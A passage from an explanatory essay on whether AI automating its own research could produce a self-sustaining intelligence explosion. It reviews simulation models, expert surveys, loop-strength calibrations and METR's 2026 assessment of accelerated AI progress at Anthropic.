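The first row has some theory behind it, but the others are mostly guesses. The brain has about 10^14 connections but, at one piece of data per second, takes in only about 10^9 pieces in 30 years. Under Chinchilla scaling, a language model should train on about 20 pieces of text per parameter. If the same rule applied to brains, a better balance could save about 4.5 orders of magnitude, but the rule may not apply because brains work differently.

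Multiplied together, the gains come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper figure to 10 because some gains may overlap and 14 seems extremely high. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude below human learning gives 6 to 16. Effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, so they treat each order of magnitude as one year of AI progress at the recent pace.

A gain of this size would far exceed the largest historical gain they cite, a 100-fold improvement in training efficiency over three years. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 100-fold figure measures the drop in compute needed to reproduce an old capability. The limit concerns how much more capable a system developers could train with the same compute, and there may be more room for improvement on that measure. Davidson accepted this point when a reader raised it.

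### Returns that shrink along the way

A constant r above 1 would produce infinite software in finite time, so Davidson and Houlden make r fall as software approaches its limit. After each doubling, the simulation applies two rules:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

next r = current r − r₀/N

Here r₀ is the starting value of r, and N is the number of doublings between the starting point and the limit. After N/2 doublings, r is half its starting value. At the limit, r is zero and progress stops.

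They assume that software has recently doubled every three months and accounted for half of AI progress. One year of overall progress therefore equals eight doublings of software, and the median distance of 11 years equals 88 doublings. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after a sixth of the distance. With p = 0.3, the pace of progress by then is only about 1.3 times what it was just after automation. If r starts at 2.4, it stays above 1 for 58 per cent of the distance, and the pace rises more than fiftyfold.

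For convenience, Davidson and Houlden assume that returns decline in a straight line in every draw. They acknowledge that returns might instead collapse much earlier, if further progress required enormous experiments, or stay high until software was within a factor of ten of its limit.

### What the simulation finds

The results are in years of overall AI progress at the recent pace. Three years is roughly the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5. Because compute is fixed, three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. The last column below shows what the initial speed-up alone would produce if the pace then stayed constant and software had no limit.

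| Outcome | Full simulation | Initial speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress within 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years within 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years within 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years within 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Davidson and Houlden round the one-year figures to 60 and 20 per cent and advise readers to trust at most one digit.

At a constant pace, fitting three years of progress into one requires a sixfold software speed-up, and 60 per cent of the draws are above 6. This is almost the same as the full result. Acceleration makes some runs faster, but falling returns and nearby limits make others slower, and over a year these effects happen to balance. The one-year figures are therefore weak evidence about r. Acceleration has a clearer effect over four months, roughly doubling the chance of three years of progress.

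An r above 1 is neither necessary nor sufficient for fast takeoff in this model. The next table shows the most progress in any single year, with p = 0.3 and a distance of 11 years.

| Initial speed-up | Starting r | Progress in the fastest year |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.8 | about 3.5 years |
| 2 | 1.2 | about 1.3 years |
| 8 | 1.2 | about 4.4 years |
| 8 | 2.4 | more than 10 years |

In the first row, progress slows from the start, but it begins so fast that more than three years' worth happens in one year. In the second row, progress accelerates but barely exceeds the recent pace. The distance to the limits also matters. In 40 per cent of draws, software has less than ten years of progress left, so no value of r can produce ten years' worth.

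Davidson and Houlden also tested two variants. The first requires training runs to shorten whenever progress speeds up. The chance of three years of progress in one stays at about 57 per cent, partly because this variant also lets training runs lengthen when progress slows, which softens the slowdown. The second introduces automation gradually over five years, beginning with AI that adds 10 per cent to the pace of software progress. The chance of three years in one is then 59 per cent, and the chance of ten years in one rises to 32 per cent. Most of that rise probably comes from different inputs, since this variant starts earlier, with a median r of 1.7 and three more orders of magnitude of room for improvement. Davidson told a reader that the gradual version would be slower if the inputs were unchanged.

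### The same range, different odds

The share of draws in which progress initially accelerates depends only on the distribution of r, and it changes a lot when a forecaster moves or reshapes the range.

| Distribution of r | Draws with r above 1 |
|---|---|
| Log-uniform, 0.4 to 3.6 | 58% |
| Uniform, 0.4 to 3.6 | 81% |
| Log-uniform, both ends halved (0.2 to 1.8) | 27% |
| Log-uniform, both ends doubled (0.8 to 7.2) | 90% |
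| Log-uniform, narrower with the same median (0.8 to 1.8) | 72% |

For the log-uniform range, the share of draws above 1 is ln(3.6)/ln(3.6/0.4), or 58 per cent. A uniform distribution with the same endpoints has a median of 2 instead of 1.2, so many more draws fall above 1. A log-uniform distribution is the more natural choice for a ratio because it treats overestimating by a factor of three the same as underestimating by a factor of three, though this doesn't justify the choice of endpoints.

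Halving or doubling the range is well within the disagreement about r. Changing the measure of research effort for language models moves r by a factor of two, and so does dropping the adjustment for capability. Two careful analysts could therefore agree on every measurement but report a 27 per cent and a 90 per cent chance of initial acceleration. The last row shows that narrowing the range raises the probability, because the median is above 1, so a forecaster who is overconfident about r will also be overconfident about acceleration.

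### Forty-nine per cent of draws

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* applies the same procedure to its model of partial automation, with 200,000 draws of six inputs. Progress accelerates in that model only if both efficiency and capability improve fast enough.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both fast enough | 49% |
| Only capability fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency fast enough | 7% |
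| Neither fast enough | 7% |

The 49 per cent figure is a share of draws from distributions that the author chose to cover the published evidence, and the paper warns against reading it as the probability of a software intelligence explosion. Even if the model were correct, the data would be too noisy and too focused on the past to support a precise probability.

Efficiency alone is fast enough in 56 per cent of draws, and Davidson and Houlden's r exceeds 1 in 58 per cent. The two figures are close largely by coincidence, because r includes capability gains and a penalty for scarce experiment compute, both of which the efficiency condition leaves out.

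The simulation is more useful for showing which measurements matter. If an explosion counts as 1 and any other outcome as 0, the variance across draws is 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25. A sensitivity analysis estimates how much that variance would fall, on average, if researchers learned one input exactly and stayed uncertain about the rest. Learning the growth rate of efficiency would cut it by 45 per cent, to about 0.14, which is the variance of an event with a probability of 84 per cent.

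Learning how fast research effort has grown would remove 11 per cent, and none of the other four inputs would remove more than 2 per cent by itself. All five together would remove 24 per cent. The rest depends on how the inputs combine, since a given rate of efficiency growth may be enough for an explosion if research effort grew slowly but not if it grew quickly. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produces an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fastest fifth.

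This ranking is a good reason to measure efficiency inside leading companies, where the best models are. But it covers only the inputs the model contains, so it leaves out, for example, the value of learning how easily AI researchers can do without experiments. Low scores also depend on the chosen ranges. The elasticity of substitution between research tasks scores only 2 per cent partly because capability is rarely the tighter constraint in these draws. If real research contains many more long tasks than the benchmark data, that elasticity would matter more.

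### Precision and guesswork

In the discussion of Davidson and Houlden's paper, one critic objected that the analysis looked far more rigorous than its evidence justified. The critic's main example was the 3- to 30-fold gain from a better learning algorithm. Nothing in the paper ruled out a gain of 300-fold or 3 million-fold, and known physical limits hardly constrain the figure. Half of the evidence on the initial speed-up came from asking five people to guess. The critic argued that casual readers would see equations and a simulation and assume that measurements supported the forecast.

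Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code. The paper is long because it examines each input from several angles, which he thought improved the estimates. Writing down the mathematics also lets other people see the assumptions, replace them and recalculate the results. He thought the predictions would have been worse without the simulation, because he would have had to judge by intuition how several uncertain quantities combine.

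He conceded more about the limits, agreeing that the true uncertainty was much wider than his range and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. He also withdrew the word "exactly" from a description of the paper as forecasting how big the explosion would be. But he maintained that the paper had some evidence on the subject. For instance, if r is already below 1 when automation arrives, progress fades long before the limit matters, and ten orders of magnitude is a large gain by the standards of most technologies.

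A second reader pointed out that Davidson had added up the possible gains over human learning wrongly, getting 12 orders of magnitude instead of 14. Davidson reran the simulation with an upper bound of 16 in place of 10. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about 10 percentage points from a base of roughly 15%. The ten-year figure therefore depends much more on the guesses about limits, and the critic's complaint weakens it much more. The three-year figure depends mainly on the initial speed-up, for which there is at least some indirect evidence, though most of it is opinion.

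Simulation is still better than multiplying medians because the outcomes are so skewed. With median inputs, the fastest year contains about 4.4 years of progress, but nearly a fifth of the simulated draws exceed ten years. These percentages come from the simulation, not from observing how often such explosions happen.

### Forecasting through research taste

The AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, published a version of its *AI Futures Model* in December 2025. The model relies less on r and focuses instead on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. A company with fixed compute can run only so many experiments, so in the model, most of an explosion would come from choosing better ones.

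Takeoff begins with an automated coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff, though people still direct the research. Automated coding speeds up experiments, and AI's research taste improves until it matches that of the best human researcher, at which point no human researchers are needed. The final stage leads to superintelligence, defined in the model as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best people by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

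In the last stage, progress accelerates on fixed chips if taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The parameter r summarises the same balance, but it is based on how many AI researchers a stock of chips can run, whereas the model measures research productivity through the quality of decisions. The model also allows compute to keep growing.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, reported the model's results with his own inputs and then adjusted them by judgement.

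| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Model | Lifland's adjusted forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Under 3 years | 43% | 60% |

He raised the probabilities mainly because the model leaves out automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and because companies with abundant AI labour could choose research that needs less compute. The second adjustment was 17 percentage points, so the 60 per cent figure depends as much on his opinion as on the model.

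These figures aren't directly comparable with Davidson and Houlden's because Lifland starts measuring earlier, before AI has automated research direction. He also measures the time to reach a stated capability, not the time to make a stated number of years' progress. Under both approaches, takeoff within a year is plausible but far from certain. This agreement isn't independent confirmation, since the AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameters have empirical support and the rest are intuitive guesses. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of its forecasters, trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on when automation will arrive.

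### Errors that more draws can't reveal

A simulation varies the parameters of a single model, so an error in the model's equations affects every draw. Davidson and Houlden set σ to 1 in every draw, so no draw can reproduce the ceiling on research effort that a σ below 1 would impose, however wide the range for r. Their model also assumes smooth progress, so it leaves out both a sudden new approach to AI and a dead end soon after automation.

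The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how much a model's form can matter. Its December 2025 model puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its earlier model did. Most of the shift came from changes in how the model treats AI's contribution to research, rather than from new evidence. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the newer version for being too sensitive to time horizons. One of that version's 33 parameters, which controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon become easier, can move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters. A smaller model is easier to check but can omit something important. Comparing several models therefore gives a better idea of the error caused by a model's form than taking more draws from one of them.

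Correlations between inputs can also change the odds. Davidson and Houlden draw r and p independently, although both contain λ and labour's weight. Suppose p is 0.6 instead of 0.3. If r stays at 1.2, β has to rise from 0.25 to 0.5, and the pace grows by about 7 per cent with each doubling of software. If β stays at 0.25, r rises to 2.4 and the pace grows by about 27 per cent. Davidson and Houlden argue that the best evidence is about r itself, so a higher p should change their view of β. This is reasonable, but it doesn't cover the initial speed-up, which they also draw independently. The initial speed-up and r should both be low if experiments are a severe bottleneck and high if experiments matter little. Linking them would produce more draws at both extremes.

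Davidson roughly estimated that tripling compute would double or triple the pace of the process. He expected a smaller effect on total progress in a year, because software progress slows fairly quickly once r is below 1.

People could also deliberately slow the process. The simulation assumes that nobody pauses to understand new systems, test their safety or assess legal risks. If such checks made every step take three times as long, a year would contain only as much progress as four months do in the original simulation. The published results imply that the chance of at least three years' progress in a year would then fall from 57 to 41 per cent, and the chance of at least ten years' progress from 18 to 12 per cent. Given these inputs, even a large uniform slowdown leaves a substantial chance of fast progress. Stopping research altogether would have a much larger effect, but whether a company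 or government would do that is a political question that a distribution for r can't capture.

### Asking people directly

Surveys don't require choosing a model, although each respondent presumably has one in mind. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI experts about the future of their field, asked them how likely the intelligence explosion argument was to be broadly correct. In the argument as the survey described it, AI does nearly all research and development, and a feedback loop makes technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years.

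| Answer | Share of 299 responses |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

The median answer was "about even", and taking the middle of each range gives an average of about 44 per cent. Few respondents were confident either way. The question covers technology in general, which includes slow physical work, so a tenfold acceleration there would be harder to achieve than a tenfold acceleration of AI software. It also does not cover when AI will do nearly all the research.

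A smaller survey, by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, did set a date. It asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record on other subjects, how likely it was that before 2029 effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018. The specialists' median probability was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent. Both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to accelerate that much and expected the fastest gains to come from improvements after pretraining.

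These answers are consistent with Davidson and Houlden's 57 per cent, which assumes that AI has already automated the research. If the chance of full automation in time were about 35 per cent, multiplying it by 57 per cent would also give 20 per cent. The survey's conditional questions make a better comparison. Asked to assume that a panel of experts had agreed AI could replace human researchers, the specialists thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

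The groups came closer to agreeing when they assumed that AI outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month, with medians of 20.5 per cent for specialists and 18 per cent for superforecasters. Such a result would mainly change the sceptics' minds. Beating people on day-long research tasks would have changed either group's forecasts little, because many participants already expected it by 2027. METR treats the medians as no more than suggestive, because there were only 18 participants and some of their answers to certain questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

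## What measurements inside AI companies show

Most of the simulations begin when AI does all the research. No company has reached that point, but AI already does enough of the work to affect its pace, and several companies have published figures on how much it helps. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers examine its internal data. Interpreting such evidence requires a version of the threshold r = 1 that applies while people still do much of the research.

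### A condition that allows for human researchers

Cunningham and colleagues divide the feedback loop into steps that a company could measure separately. Better software makes AI models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and research effort improves the software. Let u be the percentage by which capability rises when software efficiency rises by 1 per cent, and v the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1 per cent.

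A 1 per cent gain in A then adds uv per cent to research effort, and therefore λuv per cent to the speed of progress. The existing stock of ideas contributes another 1 − β per cent, as in the fully automated case, and self-sustaining acceleration again requires a total above 1:

(1 − β) + λuv > 1

Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β gives

r × v × u > 1

The left side is the strength of the loop. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort is proportional to efficiency (R = cA), so uv = 1 and the condition is again r > 1. While people still do much of the work, a gain in software usually raises effort by a smaller proportion. If uv is 0.5, for example, r has to exceed 2.

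Capability has no natural unit, so Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. ECI rises by a roughly constant number of points each time training compute is multiplied by a given factor, so they define capability as e raised to the power of the ECI. One ECI point is then one log point of capability. The choice of unit doesn't affect the strength of the loop, because changing the unit moves u and v in opposite directions.

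### Fifteen per cent needed, nine per cent estimated

Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, because software efficiency, staff and chips have all been growing roughly threefold a year. They set u to 6.5, the slope of a regression of ECI on the logarithm of training compute. This assumes that doubling efficiency improves a model as much as doubling compute does, which may not hold if the benefits of new algorithms depend on scale.

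With r = 1 and u = 6.5, v must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold at Anthropic if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

Nobody has measured that effect directly. As a rough substitute, Cunningham and colleagues look at the 16 points between Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At the start of that period, studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive, and one found that it slowed them down. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that they were about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is

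ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9 per cent a point. Multiplying by 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.56. By this estimate, the loop is a little over half as strong as it would have to be to sustain itself.

The loop is probably getting stronger. The estimate is an average over 16 points, so it gives early models, which helped little, as much weight as later ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The result also depends on r. If r were 1.89, the estimate for language models based on counts of papers, the same 9 per cent would put the loop just above the threshold. In a METR note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

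### Why another estimate is lower

The technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the calibration implies a factor of less than two. Uncertainty about v, which measures how strongly research effort responds to capability, could explain the whole difference.

The 9 per cent figure is based on the assumption that making staff four times as productive quadruples research effort. But research also needs compute for experiments, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. If staff contribute a third of research effort and σ is 1, making them four times as productive raises effort only 1.6-fold. Staff may also have overestimated the gain. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of between 1.4-fold and 2-fold. The table shows the loop strength under each assumption, with r = 1, u = 6.5 and the gain spread over 16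 ECI points.

| Gain in staff productivity | Loop strength if staff provide all research effort | Loop strength if staff provide one third |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 0.19 |

If the share is one-third and the gain is between 2-fold and 4-fold, the loop would have to be about 5 to 11 times stronger, which is close to Naam's range.

A second method, also from Cunningham and colleagues, uses spending instead of surveys. Data on how developers can trade training compute for inference compute imply that a gain of one ECI point is equivalent to having 15 to 30 per cent more AI workers. The effect on total research effort depends on AI workers' share of research spending. If that share is 10 per cent, one point adds 1.5 to 3 per cent to effort, and the loop strength is between 0.1 and 0.2. With r = 1, reaching the threshold would require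 AI workers to account for at least half of research spending.

No leading company publishes that share. It is rising quickly, and a company still learning to use AI workers may spend less on them than they are worth. The lower estimates count experiments as part of research effort, which makes them more realistic than the 0.56 in that respect, but they could soon be out of date.

### What staff and companies report

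The fourfold figure is one of several that Anthropic's staff have reported. In November 2025, the heaviest users reported a median speed-up of 2-fold and a mean above 3-fold with Claude Opus 4.5, according to a forum post by Wunan. By the autumn of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

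In the calibration, effort has to rise by 0.15 log points per ECI point. If accurate, a doubling between two models (0.69 log points) would meet this condition as long as the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5. If staff provided only a third of research effort, the gap would have to be less than 1.5 points.

But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a literal fourfold gain as one that would be worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and while thinking. The author considered such a gain very unlikely. An engineer who finishes a coding task in a quarter of the time, or takes on a side project that wasn't worthwhile before, may report a fourfold gain even though research isn't going four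 times as fast.

Some samples were also small. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites an internal survey of 18 researchers, one of whom thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report from February and concluded that a staff survey of this kind provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its sample size, wording and coarse questions. The later figures came from informal Slack polls, so they have some of the same problems. The upward trend is more informative than the levels, as long as staff haven't become more generous in their answers.

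Figures on code are more objective but measure research less directly. Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and its engineers were merging about eight times as much code as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Tom's Hardware adds that nobody had audited these numbers, which Anthropic published days after filing to go public.

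Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to work out what an eightfold rise in code implies for research output. If coding used to take half of researchers' time and every result needs fixed amounts of coding and other work, even instant coding could only double the number of results, and therefore the amount of code. An eightfold rise would then mean either that AI has also sped up the other work or that people now use more code for each result, for instance by testing ideas they would once have skipped. In the second case, research output could have risen much less than eightfold. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

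Anthropic's automation index, which records how much of the company's AI research Claude leads, is closer to the quantity that matters. At the August 2026 level of 26 per cent, handing over that work would by itself make research at least 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35 times, as fast. This is far below a 12-fold gain, but the index leaves out work that people lead with AI's help, and Anthropic told METR that most of the acceleration came from such help. The index can therefore be low even when the speed-up is large. It will become more important if AI begins to run whole projects, because people will then hold up less of the work.

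### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the pace of progress. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, measures of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees. The benchmark data included three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October.

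METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which combines benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

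METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* puts the share at perhaps 80 per cent, with considerable uncertainty. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, and other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain how long it had lasted.

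METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data. It found no evidence of a significant one in the next 12 months, but its view changed several times as it got more information, and it isn't confident in the result. If correct, this finding counts against the strictest versions of the argument that a shortage of experiments will stop the loop. It doesn't show what would happen with a fixed number of chips, because Anthropic's compute was still growing.

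In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall pace of AI progress. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report. If software used to supply half of AI progress and compute growth hasn't changed, software has to improve three times as fast as before to double the total. If software used to supply two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

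Cotra also assumes that labour and experiment compute have equal weight and that σ is 1, so the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Allowing for some uncertainty, she takes software progress to be 2 to 3 times as fast, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress uses up easy ideas faster, so the required gain in labour keeps growing, and she puts it at about tenfold by late 2026. This is close to the 12-fold gain that staff report, but the match depends on weighting labour and compute equally. If compute had a weight of two thirds, making software progress three times as fast would require 27 times as much labour. The reported gain is below that, so either compute has a smaller weight or AI labour doesn't explain the whole acceleration.

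### Compute, baselines and redactions

Larger training runs are the most obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration. METR, which had Anthropic's figures for training compute in many areas, was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Anthropic was using more compute than before, but growth at the old rate would only have kept progress at the old pace. If efficiency had been growing 3-fold a year and training compute 4.5-fold, compute growth would have had to rise to about 60-fold a year to double the pace of overall progress by itself.

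80,000 Hours describes a response in which the philosopher Toby Ord objects that a single unusually large run could distort the trend. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and after allowing for a one-time jump, Ord estimates that progress is about 1.4 times as fast as before. The size of this correction is plausible, because at the earlier growth rates, a run about 3.7 times larger than the trend would add half a year's progress. That is the difference between a year at 1.9 times the earlier pace and a year at 1.4 times. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had earlier suggested that if Mythos Preview used more compute than the trend, later models might return to a slower pace.

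The strongest reply to Ord's objection is that METR didn't rely mainly on the benchmark trend. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher whom 80,000 Hours cites, points out that the trend was the part of the evidence that Anthropic allowed METR to publish. METR says the redacted evidence made it take a doubling more seriously, but outsiders can't check whether that evidence answers the objection.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or its earlier progress may have been unusually slow, and either would make its recent pace look faster by comparison. Leaving out unreleased models also lowers the estimate, to about 1.7 according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards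 Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi). Almost all of METR's variations still gave a result near 2, and the economist Karthik Tadepalli, who checked public data expecting to find a flaw, said he came away convinced.

Progress has also accelerated before for reasons that had little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI found that separate trends for reasoning models and earlier models fitted the data best on three of four measures. On those three, reasoning models showed a one-time jump followed by progress two to three times as fast. The fourth showed no acceleration. Several other curves fitted almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the exact rate. METR's study has the same statistical problem and a shorter record, so its internal evidence about causes is especially important.

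Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, but it accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public received a verdict without the evidence. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining the speed-up in detail would show competitors how to go faster, and he acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive. Both reasons are credible, but the redacted details are the ones that would show whether the loop can sustain itself.

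The journalists Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment from AI companies, though the companies do give it free access to their models. METR's independence makes the headline figure more credible than Anthropic's own claims. But METR still depended on Anthropic for data, and the company withheld a small amount that it considered too sensitive to share even privately.

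The benchmarks also cover well-specified tasks, which a computer can usually grade. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could become much better at optimising algorithms without improving as quickly at less clearly defined work. Algorithms could then improve at an accelerating rate while broader capabilities did not. But METR notes that benchmark growth has sometimes understated the real effects of new models.

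### Why a doubled pace doesn't show that r exceeds 1

METR found that progress at Anthropic has sped up. The value of r determines what happens next, and the data so far are consistent with at least three futures.

In the first, AI gives research a single boost. Suppose that new coding tools tripled the rate of software progress in October 2025 and then stopped improving, while human staff and compute kept growing as before. If software had supplied half of AI progress, the overall pace would have doubled immediately. Growing difficulty would then have slowed progress again. In the law of motion, with β = 0.5 and software previously growing by 1 log point a year, the rate of software progress after t years, relative to the old rate, is

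1 / (1 − ⅔ e^(−t/2))

This falls from 3 to 2.1 after six months and 1.7 after a year. The overall pace falls from 2 to about 1.3 over that year, averaging about 1.6. That average is within METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the benchmark trend is consistent with a single boost that is already fading.

In the second future, feedback multiplies the growth that comes from outside inputs but can't replace it. Suppose that hiring and additional compute would by themselves keep effective compute growing at a rate g₀. Let s be the strength of the loop. If growth settles at a new rate g, feedback contributes s × g of it, so

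g = g₀ + sg, and therefore g = g₀/(1 − s)

| Loop strength s | Eventual pace compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 0.67 | 3 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 1 or more | keeps rising |

A loop with half the strength needed to sustain itself can therefore double the pace of progress for as long as staff and compute keep growing. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to loop strengths between about 0.2 and 0.7 if AI caused the whole acceleration and the pace has settled. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues gives 0.56, so METR's result is compatible with their conclusion that the loop isn't self-sustaining. The agreement is only suggestive because both figures are rough and the pace may not have settled.

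In the third future, the loop is already stronger than 1, or soon will be, and Anthropic's doubled pace will keep rising. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR mentions evidence that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, which fits this future better than the first. The growing gains that staff report also suggest that effort is still rising, but that would happen in the second future too, because models keep improving as compute grows.

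Another year of benchmark data could probably test the first possibility, a fading boost. In the example, the overall pace would average only about 1.2 times the old rate during the second year. If it stayed near 2 times the old rate, with a confidence interval as wide as METR's, a fading boost of this kind would no longer fit the data. Telling the second possibility from the third would take longer, because a loop with a strength of 0.8 would also speed up progress for some time before levelling off.

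Measuring the loop directly would be faster. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the growth of their algorithmic efficiency and the compute used to train recent models, because estimates since 2024 are poor. They also ask for a breakdown of research spending into staff, data, experiments and running AI workers. To measure v, they suggest randomly assigning researchers models of different capability and comparing their output. If each new ECI point raised research output by less than about 15 per cent even at the leading edge, self-sustaining acceleration would be unlikely at present, assuming r is near 1. A larger effect would favour acceleration, even if benchmark scores had not yet begun to rise much faster.

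None of these measurements would directly show what happens on a fixed stock of chips. For that, researchers would need to know how much software progress slows when a company's experiment compute stops growing. METR excludes faster compute scaling, but that doesn't answer this question, because compute can be essential to progress even when it grows at a constant rate.

### Anthropic's threshold

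Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards it plans to adopt as its models become more capable, includes a criterion for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra's summary of the version that took effect in July 2026, the criterion is met only if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research, and not from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

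The threshold is about the pace of progress, not whether acceleration can sustain itself. A loop strength of 0.5 would eventually be enough to reach it. The threshold is still a sensible warning sign, because a company that makes two years' progress in one has half as much time to test each advance, whatever the value of r. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be closely monitoring its internal AI development by the time it reached the threshold.

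Anthropic's stated position changed within about three months. Its August 2026 risk report acknowledged that AI had made research significantly faster, but put the effect below a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) notes that Anthropic had also become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were too easy to register further gains. The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but also considered a factor above two plausible.

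METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements, so "less than a factor of two" misled readers about how close the threshold was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

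The study changed some forecasters' minds. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and afterwards said he had been seriously wrong. The study led him to consider superintelligence within one to two years much more likely than he had before. Shlegeris gives about a one in three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within a year. Both forecasts go well beyond what METR measured, since they depend on whether the acceleration continues and whether progress on well-specified tasks carries over to other work.

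In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already met it. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic said in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold, citing both the current pace and what it expects from its next models. The company said it was evaluating the implications but did not announce specific measures. McCandlish had promised an internal analysis of the pace of progress and new safety and security steps within weeks.
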